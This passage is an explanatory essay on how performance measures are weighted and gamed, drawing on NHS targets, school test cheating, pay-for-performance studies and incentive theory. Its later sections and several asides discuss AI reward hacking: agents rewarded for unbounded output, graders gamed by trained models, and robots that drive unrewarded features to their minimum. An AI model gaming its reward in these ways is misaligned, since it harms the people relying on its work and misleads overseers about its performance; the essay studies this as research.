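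For criminal courts, the ONS used to give equal weight to reoffending and to the speed of cases. The UK Statistics Authority looked for values that would not change with the government, and found them in the five purposes of sentencing in the Criminal Justice Act 2003. The Authority assigned crime reduction and rehabilitation to reoffending, and punishment, reparation to victims and protection of the public to speed. Weighting each purpose equally gave reoffending 40% and speed 60%.

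The Act doesn't say that the five purposes matter equally, and protecting the public seems to have at least as much to do with reoffending as with speed. Moving that one purpose would reverse the weights. Suppose the reoffending measure improves by 10% and the speed measure gets worse by 8%:

| Weight on reoffending | Weight on speed | Change in measured quality |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | −0.8% |
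| 50% | 50% | +1.0% |
| 60% | 40% | +2.8% |

Parliament supplied the list, but statisticians decided how to turn it into numbers. In this example, their decision determines whether the courts appear to have got better or worse.

### When collecting more is not better

For many services, more output is better. Tax administration is different because the legislature sets how much tax is due. The UK Statistics Authority calls this a bounded outcome. If HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK's main tax authority, collects too little, public services lose money. If it collects too much, it overtaxes people, and the extra revenue has no value as output.

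Suppose an AI agent handles the tax affairs of two people who each owe £1,000. It collects £1,300 from one and £800 from the other. With *c* for the amount collected from a person and *d* for the amount due, there are two obvious ways to reward it:

unbounded reward = Σ *c*

bounded reward = −Σ |*c* − *d*|

The unbounded reward is £2,100, more than the £2,000 for getting both cases right. The bounded reward is −£500, compared with zero for getting both right. The bounded reward has to add up the errors case by case, because the total is only £100 too high and doesn't reflect most of the harm.

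The bounded reward requires someone to know *d*, and in a disputed case it may take an inspector or a tribunal to establish it. The reward also treats a pound too much as being as bad as a pound too little. Weighting the two errors equally is another choice of weight, and a taxpayer on a low income might reasonably object to it.

The UK's statistics don't yet have a bounded measure of this kind. The ONS counts taxpayers and, as a stopgap, adjusts the weight of each tax for the revenue it raises per pound spent on collecting it. This sensibly rewards a shift towards taxes that are cheap to collect, but it doesn't distinguish correct payments from excessive ones. The UK Statistics Authority wants the ONS to add a measure of the tax gap, the difference between the tax people should pay and what HMRC collects.

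The Authority contrasts tax with operations. It sees no upper limit for operations because people are unlikely to volunteer for surgery they don't need. This is too optimistic. Patients usually rely on a surgeon to tell them whether they need an operation, so a hospital can perform too many.

Many aims for AI agents are also bounded. A pupil needs enough practice, and a worried parent needs enough information, but a reward that grows with every extra exercise or fact keeps pushing the agent to provide more than they need. A developer can remove this incentive by capping the reward once the agent has provided enough. If too much does harm, as in taxation, the reward also has to fall when the agent overshoots.

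### Does a richer country get more from the same lesson?

Weights can also change over time. Atkinson's principle C from 2005 holds that public services become more valuable as the economy grows. Suppose a degree raises earnings by 10%. It adds £2,000 a year for someone who would otherwise earn £20,000. If typical earnings rise from £20,000 to £30,000, after allowing for inflation, the same degree adds £3,000, or 50% more.

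If statisticians counted that increase as output, universities would appear to produce 50% more while giving the same lectures to the same number of students. Critics objected that applying the principle would confuse value with quantity, like counting a barber's higher prices as more haircuts.

Atkinson (2010) accepted the criticism in *Measuring Health Output, Productivity and Equity*. He still believed the value rises, but said it had been a mistake to count the increase as quantity. He thought the original argument was easier to defend for fire services, presumably because a richer country has more property to save from each fire.

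Atkinson kept the principle, but for deciding how much to spend. Health care tends to become more expensive because doctors' pay has to keep up with pay in industries where productivity rises faster. In his simplified example, doctors' only job is to get other people back to work. If everyone's wages double, a doctor costs twice as much, but each day of sickness she prevents is also worth twice as much, so the right number of doctors stays the same. This seems the better use of the principle. The UK Statistics Authority nevertheless kept the principle in its 2025 review, 15 years after Atkinson revised it.

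An AI tutor rewarded for its pupils' predicted earnings would have the same fault as the original principle, because its score would rise whenever wages rose, even if its teaching stayed the same.

### When cost stood in for need

A weight can also depend on who receives the service. Atkinson suggested that productivity statistics could count a benefit to the poorest fifth of people five times as much as the same benefit to the richest fifth, with intermediate weights for the groups in between. Between 1996–97 and 2000–01, this weighting would have raised the measured growth of National Health Service output by about one percentage point, because a growing share of the service's benefits went to poorer people.

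Many American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and use software to choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used commercial algorithm at a large teaching hospital. The programme was meant for patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm used the predicted cost of each patient's care as a proxy for need.

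The algorithm didn't use patients' race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But the health system spent an average of $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Poorer access to care was one likely reason. The algorithm therefore gave Black patients lower scores than their illnesses justified.

Patients at or above the 97th percentile of the score qualified automatically for the programme. At that threshold, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients. The researchers simulated a selection that replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally sick at the threshold. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

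The researchers also trained new models on the same hospital's data and changed only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Choosing the target meant deciding who would get help, though the people who chose it probably saw it as a technical detail.

The product's developer worked with the researchers on a correction. At the same score, Black patients had been sicker than white patients. A new score that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced this gap by 84% in national data. The test used past records, so it doesn't show how many more Black patients entered care programmes.

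In 2021 several of the researchers published the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide that advises organisations to write down what an algorithm should ideally predict and compare this with what it actually predicts. A 2024 US federal rule required health providers and insurers to look for decision tools that use inputs such as race, sex or age, and to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination. The fault in this case was in the target, so a hospital that checked only the inputs could have missed it.

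### Who sets the weights for an AI system?

The physicians who wrote HealthBench's rubrics also decided how many points each criterion was worth, so experts set the weights, as in Denmark. Physicians are well placed to judge that a baby with a fever needs to go to hospital, but they have a weaker claim to decide how much a thorough answer is worth compared with a short one, because that partly depends on what the patient wants to read.

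AI companies also publish principles for how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks the company's rules first, then the instructions of the business that uses the model, then the user's. A strict ranking is an extreme set of weights, since no amount of a lower aim can outweigh a higher one. It makes conflicts easier to settle, but the company still decides the order.

A company can argue that it may design its own product and that customers who dislike it can leave. This argument is fairly good for a tutor that parents choose and pay for, but poor for an agent in a benefit office, because claimants can't go elsewhere. People who answer to the public should set the weights there, and the office should publish them so that claimants can challenge them. Legislation will seldom specify the weights, as the courts' weights show, so officials would still have to choose and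 defend them.

Another option is to ask the public directly. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the results (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). The model showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics.

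The experiment shows that public input can work technically, but it doesn't settle whether the process is legitimate. Only Americans took part, although people in many countries use such models, and the researchers decided which statements to remove or combine. They also favoured statements that different groups of voters supported. This is a reasonable way to find common ground, but it tends to leave out the questions people disagree on, which are the ones that most need a weight.

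A benefit office choosing between two AI agents could at least score them using several defensible sets of weights. If one agent is faster and the other makes fewer mistakes, the winner may change with the weights, as the assessment of the courts did. The choice would then fall to someone with the authority to decide how many days of delay are as bad as one wrong refusal.

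## What happened when pay and rankings depended on the measure?

In 2001 the Department of Health in England began rating each NHS trust, an organisation that runs hospitals or other health services, from zero to three stars. The rating combined about 50 measures and gave priority to a few key targets, including waiting times. The department published the ratings every year. Managers of successful trusts gained more freedom, and managers of failing ones could lose their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, called this system "targets and terror" and compared it with Soviet planning, which had early successes but suffered from chronic gaming and poor quality.

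Reported performance improved greatly. In 2002, 23% of emergency department patients spent more than four hours there, but by the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did, although more people were coming. Ambulance services had had a target since 1996 of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and in 1999–2000 some managed only 40%. Once the target counted towards star ratings, even the worst service reached nearly 70%. By March 2003 almost nobody in England had been waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, the shares waiting that long were 10%, 16% and 22%.

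Bevan and Hood could not tell how much of this was real. Much of the data came from the trusts that the government was rating, and nobody audited it systematically. In 2004–05, official figures showed 96% of emergency patients leaving within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a national survey said they had. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, but 19 percentage points is a large gap.

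### Did patients really wait less for operations?

Scotland is a useful comparison because it shared England's health policy until 1999, when the UK government handed over responsibility for health services, and then chose not to copy England's targets. In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) measured how waits changed in both countries between 1997 and 2004 and subtracted the Scottish change from the English one. This removes the effect of anything that affected both countries equally, such as a new surgical technique. They took the waits from hospitals' records of treated patients. Neither government used these records to check the targets, so the records were close to a held-out measure.

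Waits in England fell by 13 days on average relative to Scotland, and by 55 days for the tenth of patients who waited longest. The shortest waits grew by about a day. Planned admissions rose by 11%, so hospitals did not shorten waits by treating fewer people. Propper and colleagues also did not find that hospitals sent patients home sooner or admitted fewer emergencies. Death rates within 30 days of admission fell relative to Scotland, but they were no better or worse at hospitals under more pressure from the targets than at others. The targets therefore probably did not cause the fall, and they did not visibly increase deaths.

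Hospitals also gamed the target. A hospital could take a patient off the list altogether, or suspend her by recording that she was not ready for treatment, which paused the count of her waiting time. Propper and colleagues measured each hospital's pressure as the share of its waiting patients who would miss the target unless it treated them within three months. A hospital under heavy pressure admitted about 400 more patients a quarter than one under little pressure, but it also removed about 180 more from the list and suspended about 70 more.

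Some of those removals were surely legitimate, because people die, recover or go elsewhere. Propper and colleagues concluded that the removals and suspensions probably did little harm, since death rates did not rise. This is the weakest part of their case, as they partly concede, because the death rates cover only patients whom hospitals treated. They leave out anyone who was removed from the list and never had an operation.

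Published waiting lists could mislead even without strong sanctions. In December 2002 nearly 109,000 people were waiting in Scotland, but the official statistics left out the 28% whom hospitals had given special codes, for instance because they had turned down a date or doctors judged their cases a low priority. Scotland appeared to have met its 12-month target only because these patients weren't counted. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did ‘targets and terror’ Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, compared waits in England and Scotland using both versions of the Scottish list and, separately, records of treated patients. In all three comparisons, long waits became rarer in England relative to Scotland. On the more cautious estimates, the share of people waiting over six months fell by about 20% and the share waiting over a year by about 60%.

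In *Naming & Shaming*, Besley, Bevan and Burchardi (2009) made a similar comparison between England and Wales. After 2001, the two differed mainly in what happened to hospitals that failed. They too found that waits fell in England, which suggests that the consequences of failure mattered, not just the target.

The waiting-time policy had several advantages that other schemes lack. Most people agreed that waits were too long. The government announced the targets years ahead, which gave hospitals time to reorganise. Health spending was also growing, although the results hold after correcting for that growth. The targets also became stricter over time. According to OHE's *You Don’t Always Get What You Want*, the maximum wait fell from 18 months in 2000 to six months in 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008. A hospital therefore gained little by keeping many patients waiting just under one year's limit,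 because those waits would exceed the next year's.

### The four-hour target and deaths

From December 2004, English emergency departments had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of patients within four hours. The government lowered the target to 95% in 2010. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each patient who stayed longer than four hours, more than twice what it earned from the average emergency patient.

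Doctors complained that the clock was replacing their judgement, and a graph of waiting times seems to support them. The number of patients leaving rises sharply just before four hours and drops straight afterwards. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) used this spike in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* to work out what the four-hour target did. They fitted a smooth curve to patients who left before three hours or after six hours and forty minutes, assuming that the target hardly affected them. They then used the curve to estimate how many people would have left at each point in between without a target. The difference between the curve and the real numbers shows how many patients hospitals hurried through.

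The target cut the time in the department by 21 minutes for patients in that middle range, and by 59 minutes for those it moved from above four hours to below. It also made doctors admit more people, raising the chance of admission by 4.6 percentage points, a relative increase of about an eighth. These extra admissions led to no detectable increase in days in hospital or in procedures, so Gruber and colleagues think many were "placeholders" that ended the time counted toward the target. The admissions still cost the government money, and total spending on these patients rose by about 5%.

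But deaths within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14%. After a year the reduction was about 3%, so some of these patients lived only a little longer. Gruber and colleagues still reported the 14% fall in the version they published in 2023.

Two comparisons suggest that shorter waits, rather than extra admissions, saved these patients. Waits and deaths fell most among patients with the most dangerous diagnoses, but hospitals were no more likely to give those patients an extra admission. When wards were full, departments could make fewer extra admissions, yet deaths fell by about as much. The largest reductions in deaths were from conditions such as stroke and sepsis, where minutes matter, while deaths from cancer, where they seldom do, did not change.

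The estimate lacks a control group of hospitals without a target. It assumes that the patients whom hospitals hurried through were similar to those who still waited more than four hours. If those who waited were sicker in ways that the records don't show, the estimate overstates the target's benefit. Gruber and colleagues found no difference between the groups in age or in the share who came by ambulance. The hurried patients had slightly more existing illnesses, which would make the estimate too low. The cancer result also supports the estimate, because if the patients who waited longer had been generally sicker, they would probably have had more cancer deaths as well. The exact figure of 14% is uncertain, but the evidence for some benefit is good.

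The policy had a benefit, but anyone who looked only at the spike would have called it a failure. A hospital that admitted a patient to stop the clock could also get her to a specialist sooner because it was watching her waiting time. Gruber and colleagues could detect the benefit because they linked the hospital records to official death records, which no emergency department can improve by reclassifying a patient.

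### Four kinds of gaming

Hood and Piotrowska, in *Goodhart’s Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, distinguish gaming from fabrication, much as lawyers distinguish tax avoidance from tax evasion. Their example of gaming is a Soviet cartoon in which a factory with a target in tonnes meets it by making one gigantic nail. The nail is real, and making it breaks no rule. Fabrication does the same damage as gaming to anyone who relies on the measure, so the table, which shows how a hospital could game a four-hour target, includes both.

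| Kind of gaming | What the hospital does | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Falsified records | Writes down 3 hours 55 minutes for a patient who left after 4 hours 20 | A second record that the hospital doesn't control |
| Selection of easy cases | Sends complicated patients elsewhere | Data on everyone who needed care, including those whom it turned away |
| Effort crowded at a threshold | Treats a patient at 3 hours 50 minutes before a sicker one who has just arrived | The waits of all patients, not only the share under four hours |
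| Neglect of the unmeasured | Moves staff from a clinic that has no target | Measures that carry no reward |

### Falsified records

The number of ambulance arrivals should fall gradually as response times lengthen, with somewhat fewer in the ninth minute than in the eighth. In some English services, the number instead jumped just before eight minutes and fell sharply just after. Bevan and Hood report that an inspectorate, the Commission for Health Improvement, found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their times to under eight minutes.

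Services also differed in what they called a life-threatening emergency. Some put fewer than 10% of emergency calls in that category and others more than 50%, so they were not measuring the same thing. Still, inspectors did not find altered times in the other two-thirds of trusts, and the improvement was large, so some ambulances probably did arrive sooner, though nobody can say how many. Schuster's claim in *Performance, not theatre* that the ambulance targets did not produce more value for citizens therefore goes further than the evidence.

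In 2002 the Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, spot-checked reporting on planned hospital care at 41 trusts. It found errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. Dishonest trusts seem to have been a minority, but careless ones were common, and both carelessness and dishonesty make a ranking based on such figures unreliable.

In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt developed a way to detect falsified test results. They used pupils' answers to multiple-choice tests from Chicago's public schools, where low scores could have consequences for pupils and schools. A teacher who wants to raise her class's score can fill in or change answers after the pupils have gone home. If she does, the class's scores should jump that year and fall back the next, because the gain did not come from learning. She is also likely to leave the same run of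 answers on several sheets, so that, for instance, pupils who missed easy questions all get the same hard ones right.

Either sign could have an innocent cause. A good teacher raises scores, and pupils who have just studied the same topic may answer alike. Jacob and Levitt therefore looked for classrooms where both signs were far stronger than chance would explain. They estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms each year, and that it became more common when incentives grew stronger.

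The method then passed a direct test in 2002, when the school system retested a sample of classes under supervision, with staff from outside the school in charge of the answer sheets. Classes that the method had flagged lost about a year's worth of progress. Classes with large gains but ordinary answer patterns kept nearly all of those gains. The retest therefore also cleared some very good teachers whom a search for large gains alone would have flagged.

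### Selection of easy cases

In December 1990 New York began publishing the death rates of heart bypass patients at each hospital, and in 1992 it added rates for each surgeon. Pennsylvania did the same in 1992. Several studies found that deaths after bypass surgery in New York had fallen dramatically, but they all looked only at people who had the operation, and surgeons can choose whom to operate on.

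Suppose a state has 1,000 severely ill heart patients and 1,000 with mild disease. Surgery cuts the risk of death from 10% to 6% for the severely ill, but for those with mild disease the risk is 1% with or without it.

| | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill patients who have surgery | 1,000 | 500 |
| Mild patients who have surgery | 0 | 500 |
| Published death rate after surgery | 6.0% | 3.5% |
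| Deaths among all 2,000 patients | 70 | 90 |

The published rate falls by two-fifths even though 20 more people die. Both states adjusted their figures for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who examines a patient learns things that aren't on any form. Chance is also a deterrent. Bevan and Hood put the typical death rate at about 2%, so a surgeon with 100 patients a year expects two deaths, and one more would raise her rate by 50%.

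Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) avoided the problem in *Is More Information Better?* by following all elderly Americans who went to hospital with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they had surgery. Heart attack patients mostly go to the nearest hospital in an emergency, so surgeons do not choose them. To measure how ill the patients already were, the researchers used their hospital bills from the previous year.

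After publication, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania were 4% to 5% less ill by this measure, compared with those in other states, though heart attack patients as a whole were not. Surgeons operated on more people, but all the increase was among patients who had not been in hospital the year before. In a separate survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons admitted that they now accepted only healthier candidates.

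The report cards did some good, because more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which are probably better at difficult cases. On balance, though, spending rose and patients' health got worse, especially among the sickest. The data end in 1994, so they don't show whether weak hospitals later improved, as supporters of report cards had hoped.

Money can have the same effect as publicity. In an American pilot programme, hospitals paid doctors bonuses for reducing the cost of treating patients. *How do Doctors Respond to Incentives?* (Alexander, 2017) found that doctors became more likely to admit patients who could earn them a high bonus, and that they sorted patients by how healthy they were.

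But selection does not always do harm. From 1983 the US government funded local centres to train poor and unemployed people under the Job Training Partnership Act, and gave extra money to centres whose trainees found jobs at good wages. Critics expected the centres to choose applicants who would have found work anyway. James Heckman, Carolyn Heinrich and Jeffrey Smith examined this in *The Performance of Performance Standards* (2002), using an experiment that had randomly admitted some applicants and turned others away. Centres did respond to the standards, but choosing the most employable applicants did little to reduce the programme's benefit, because those applicants gained on average about as much from training as the others.

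The measure itself was the bigger disappointment, because jobs and wages soon after training only weakly predicted how much the training raised people's long-run earnings, and sometimes the relationship was negative. A centre could therefore earn its bonus with honest figures without being one of the better centres.

### Effort crowded at a threshold

If a school is judged by how many pupils score at least 50, raising one pupil's score from 48 to 51 adds a pass, while raising another's from 20 to 40 adds nothing, even though it is a much greater achievement. Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach studied such a system in *Left Behind by Design* (2010). The system was set up by the No Child Left Behind Act, a federal law that took effect in Chicago's schools in 2002 and judged schools largely by the share of pupils who reached a fixed standard.

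Neal and Schanzenbach compared fifth-graders tested under the new law with earlier fifth-graders whose scores two years before the test had been similar. Pupils in the middle of the range did noticeably better in reading and mathematics than their predecessors. The weakest did no better, and the results for the strongest were mixed. Chicago had introduced a similar system in 1996, with similar results. The gains in the middle are evidence that accountability can raise scores. But a school's pass rate doesn't reflect progress by pupils who still fail, so only the scores of all pupils could show who had been left out.

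Emergency departments made a similar trade. Gruber and colleagues found that when some patients were close to the four-hour limit, new arrivals who were likely to have a long stay waited longer. Family doctors had a target to see patients within 48 hours, and some practices met it by refusing to book appointments further ahead. Tony Blair, then prime minister, apparently had no answer when a voter raised this during the 2005 election campaign.

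A reporting date can also act as a threshold. American training centres got credit for a trainee who had a job on the day they recorded her as leaving, which could be up to 90 days after her training ended. In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (2004), Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke showed that centres raised their scores by choosing when to record departures. Centres tended to record trainees with jobs as leaving promptly and to keep unemployed ones on the books in case they found work. Near the end of the year, they also chose which failures to report before the deadline based on whether they could still earn a bonus. Courty and Marschke concluded that these practices took resources away from training.

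Some hospitals concentrated their effort on the weeks when the government measured them. Surveys by the British Medical Association, the doctors' trade union, found that hospitals brought in extra staff for emergency departments and cancelled planned operations during those weeks. Schuster calls this "storming". Patients who came in those weeks got faster care, but the figures were little evidence of how quickly patients were treated during the rest of the year.

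### Neglect of what earns nothing

One large English hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, at least 25 patients lost their sight as a result. The reported waiting times for new patients were accurate, so no audit of those figures would have found the problem. It was discovered because the clinic filled in incident forms for every patient.

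A star rating could hide such failures. Bevan and Hood cite a study that found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult intensive care. A trust could have a dangerous department or an excellent one whatever its star rating.

Neglect was much milder in one of the largest experiments with doctors' pay. In April 2004 the UK began to pay family practices for performance on more than 150 indicators, such as whether they had checked a diabetic patient's feet. At first these payments made up 20% to 25% of a practice's income. Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025) combined studies of the scheme in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme on quality*. For each indicator, they compared the share of patients who got the recommended care with the share projected from the earlier trend.

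| Indicators | Typical difference after one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Payment introduced | +6.1 percentage points | +0.7 |
| Never paid for | 0.0 | −1.9 |
| Payment withdrawn | −10.7 | −12.8 |

The figures for unpaid care come from a single study of 19 indicators by Tim Doran and colleagues. After three years, simple checks that earned nothing, such as routine measurements, had fallen 4.3 points below their trend, while unpaid treatments had hardly changed. Doctors shifted some attention towards paid work but did not abandon the rest.

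The payments achieved less than the first-year results suggested. Quality was already improving before 2004, and after three years most indicators tied to payment were close to where the earlier trend would have taken them. Anyone who simply compared 2004 with 2007 would have credited the scheme with all of that improvement. Payment worked best where performance had been poor and for tasks that take some organising, such as screening diabetic patients' eyes. For these more complex tasks, the gain was 24 points after one year and 10 after three.

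Within three years of the payments being withdrawn, recorded performance on the complex tasks fell 46 points below trend. This result is harder to explain, because performance should have held up if payment had built lasting habits, or if payment made little difference after three years. Part of the answer may be that doctors still did the work but stopped recording it. Ho and colleagues say that it is hard to tell a drop in care from a drop in recording, because the same records serve as the evidence of care and as the claim for payment.

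The size of the scheme's payments also bore no relation to the health gain expected from the work, according to *Incentive payments are not related to expected health gain*, a 2012 analysis. A practice that prioritised the best-paid work would therefore not have put its effort where patients had most to gain.

Payments seem to change what doctors do more reliably than what happens to patients. *From Volume to Value*, a 2026 review of payments for preventive care, reports the most consistent effects on activities such as screening and advice on smoking, and weaker, less consistent effects on patients' health. Most of the studies lasted two years or less, which may be too short for health to change. Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, pays hospitals by performance under a large scheme. Harvard Magazine's *Are Hospital Pay-for-Performance Programs Failing?* describes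 research on the scheme by Ashish Jha, a health economist and physician, that found no effect on death rates. The four-hour target may have done better because it rewarded speed, which directly helps some emergency patients survive.

### League tables return to England

In September 2025 NHS England began publishing quarterly league tables of trusts, based on measures such as waiting times, safety and finances. As in 2001, the government promised more freedom for the top trusts and consequences for managers of those at the bottom. That year NHS England also paid trusts to check their waiting lists and remove people who no longer needed treatment.

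A waiting list may include people who have moved away, died or paid for a private operation, and removing them saves staff the time spent trying to book them in. But a trust that is paid for removals and ranked by its waiting times gains just as much from removing someone who missed a letter and still needs a new hip.

We can't tell these cases apart from the length of the list alone. If the list shrinks while the number of operations rises, as happened in the early 2000s, the fall is at least partly a success. To find out about the rest, someone outside the trust would have to contact a random sample of the people it removed from the list, ask whether they still need treatment, and check how many soon came back with a new referral. Propper and colleagues had no such data, so nobody knows how many of the patients removed 20 years ago ever had their operations.

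## Why does rewarding the measured part of a job damage the rest?

The English hospital that delayed follow-up eye appointments had a limited number of appointments, and it gave them to the patients who counted towards its target. A teacher divides her hours in much the same way. Suppose she has ten hours a week for two kinds of skill: those that an exam tests, and those that it leaves out, such as arguing a case aloud. Pupils need both, so the value of her teaching is

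value = 2 × √(tested hours × untested hours)

| Tested hours | Untested hours | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

If the school rewards only exam skills, she shifts hours to them, as the lower rows of the table show. From the first row to the last, the measured part of her work doubles while the total value of her work falls from 10 to 0. This can happen even if the exam is perfectly accurate. The first three hours she shifts reduce the value by 2 points, and the last two reduce it by 8.

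### The multitask model

Economists long found it puzzling that employers so often pay a fixed salary to people who would respond to a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained it with a model of a worker who has more than one task. With one measured and one unmeasured task, it works like this:

1. The worker chooses *t*₁ hours of measured work and *t*₂ hours of unmeasured work. The hours cost her *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂) in effort and bring the employer a benefit *B*(*t*₁, *t*₂).
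2. The employer cannot observe the hours, only a measure *x* = *t*₁ + *e*, where *e* is noise with variance *σ*².
3. The employer pays *β* + *αx*, a salary plus a bonus at rate *α*.
4. The worker adds hours to each task until one more hour costs her as much as it pays. Measured work pays *α* an hour and unmeasured work pays nothing extra.
5. The employer chooses the *α* that makes *B* − *C* − ½*rα*²*σ*² as large as possible. Here *r* is the worker's dislike of risk, and the last term is the cost of getting her to accept an uncertain income.

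The best bonus rate is then

*α* = (*v*₁ − *kv*₂) / (1 + *rσ*²*D*)

where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the values of one more hour of measured and unmeasured work, and *k* is the number of unmeasured hours she gives up for each extra measured hour. *D* is larger the less her hours respond to pay.

If there is no noise, an extra tested hour is worth £20, and the teacher drops half an untested hour to make room for it, the best bonus depends on what an untested hour is worth. The best bonus is £10 if an untested hour is also worth £20, and zero if it is worth £40. At £60 the formula gives −£10, so the school would do best to penalise good exam results. But a teacher can always lower results without effort, and Holmstrom and Milgrom note that the best bonus can then be zero even when the measure is perfectly reliable. If the two kinds of teaching help each other, *k* is negative and the best bonus rises.

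They show that when nobody can measure an essential task in a job, a fixed salary is best, even if the worker does not mind risk. This assumes that she finds an hour of either task equally tiring, and that she will work some hours for her salary alone and divide them as the employer asks. In the opening example, a salaried teacher splits her hours evenly and produces 10. If she gets a bonus of a penny per tested hour, she spends all ten hours on the tested task and produces 0.

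This is a limiting case, since no real teacher would abandon half her job for a penny. When the UK started paying family doctors for particular tasks, performance on the unpaid ones fell by only a few percentage points. More generally, the right bonus for one task depends on how well the employer can measure the others. This fits some familiar contracts. A magazine may pay a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a salary. Home improvement contracts seldom penalise delay, even though it can be very disruptive, while commercial construction contracts often do. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this is because commercial buyers can specify and check quality, so a builder who hurries can't easily do worse work.

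### Alignment matters more than noise

Rewarding a measure can also waste effort on actions that have no value at all. The economist George Baker asked what makes a measure good to pay for, and Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, gives a simple version of the answer. Let *a*₁ be the effort a teacher puts into explaining and *a*₂ the effort she puts into drilling exam tricks:

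value = *f*₁*a*₁ + *f*₂*a*₂ + noise

measure = *g*₁*a*₁ + *g*₂*a*₂ + noise

If effort costs her ½*a*₁² + ½*a*₂² and the bonus rate is *b*, she chooses *a*₁ = *bg*₁ and *a*₂ = *bg*₂. The best rate is

*b* = (*f*₁*g*₁ + *f*₂*g*₂) / (*g*₁² + *g*₂²) = (|*f*| / |*g*|) cos *θ*

One can picture *f* and *g* as arrows with lengths |*f*| and |*g*| and an angle *θ* between them. When *θ* is zero, the same mix of actions raises both the measure and value. Paying for the measure adds no value when *θ* is a right angle.

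Suppose drilling adds nothing to what pupils know but raises marks three times as fast as explaining does, so *f* = (1, 0) and *g* = (1, 3). The angle between *f* and *g* is about 72 degrees, and the best bonus rate is 0.1. At a rate of 1, the teacher's effort would produce a value of 1 and cost her 5.

*Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives* (Kaarbøe and Olsen, 2006) includes noise and dislike of risk in the same formula by adding *rσ*² to |*g*|² in the denominator. A noisy exam can then be compared with a distorted one. In the table, *rσ*² is 1 for the noisy exam and 0 for the others, and the gain is value minus the costs of effort and risk.

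| Exam | Best bonus rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Precise, and drilling does not help | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Noisy, and drilling does not help | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Precise, but drilling helps three times as much as explaining | 0.1 | 0.05 |

In this example, the noisy exam is worth five times as much as the precise one that teachers can drill students for, so a school that chose the more reliable exam would pick the wrong one.

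A measure can correlate with the goal and still be a poor one to reward. Gibbons points out that a company's profits and share price may move together because the business cycle affects both, yet a bonus for profits can still lead managers to neglect the long run. Pupils' marks correlate with their understanding partly because both reflect family background, so the correlation doesn't show how teachers would respond to a bonus for marks. Similarly, an AI grader that agrees with physicians on ordinary replies may not agree with them on replies from a model trained to score well on it.

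Baker used the model to explain why a school system might test its pupils but not pay teachers by the results. Kaarbøe and Olsen reply that teachers may have a reason to teach to the test even without a bonus, because a head teacher may use the results to judge their talent, set later pay rises or decide who gets which class.

### Rewards that leave something out

The table of teaching hours has a close counterpart in machine learning. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled a robot whose reward covers only some of the features of the world that people care about. People want more of every feature, but the features compete for limited resources. The paper proved that if the robot reaches the state that maximises its reward, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the robot could increase its reward by giving up some of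 an omitted feature to gain more of a rewarded one.

Their example is a service that recommends videos. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, and the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. A balanced service scores 5 on each, or 20 in total. If the reward covers only the first two, the other two fall to zero, the lowest score allowed, and the first two rise to about 7.1 each. The combined score of the rewarded two rises from 10 to 14.1, but the total for all four falls from 20 to 14.1.

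The damage depends on how far the omitted features can fall. Time spent on untested teaching cannot fall below zero hours, but trust or health may have much further to drop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if an omitted feature can fall far enough and gains elsewhere cannot keep making up for it. They also assume that the robot never stops optimising. In their example, true value rises at first and falls only later.

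In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy reward is safe however training proceeds. They call a proxy "unhackable" if no change of behaviour can raise it while lowering the true reward. In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1. A reward for the attic and bedroom alone is unhackable, because raising the score never reduces the number of clean rooms. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning only the bedroom and kitchen.

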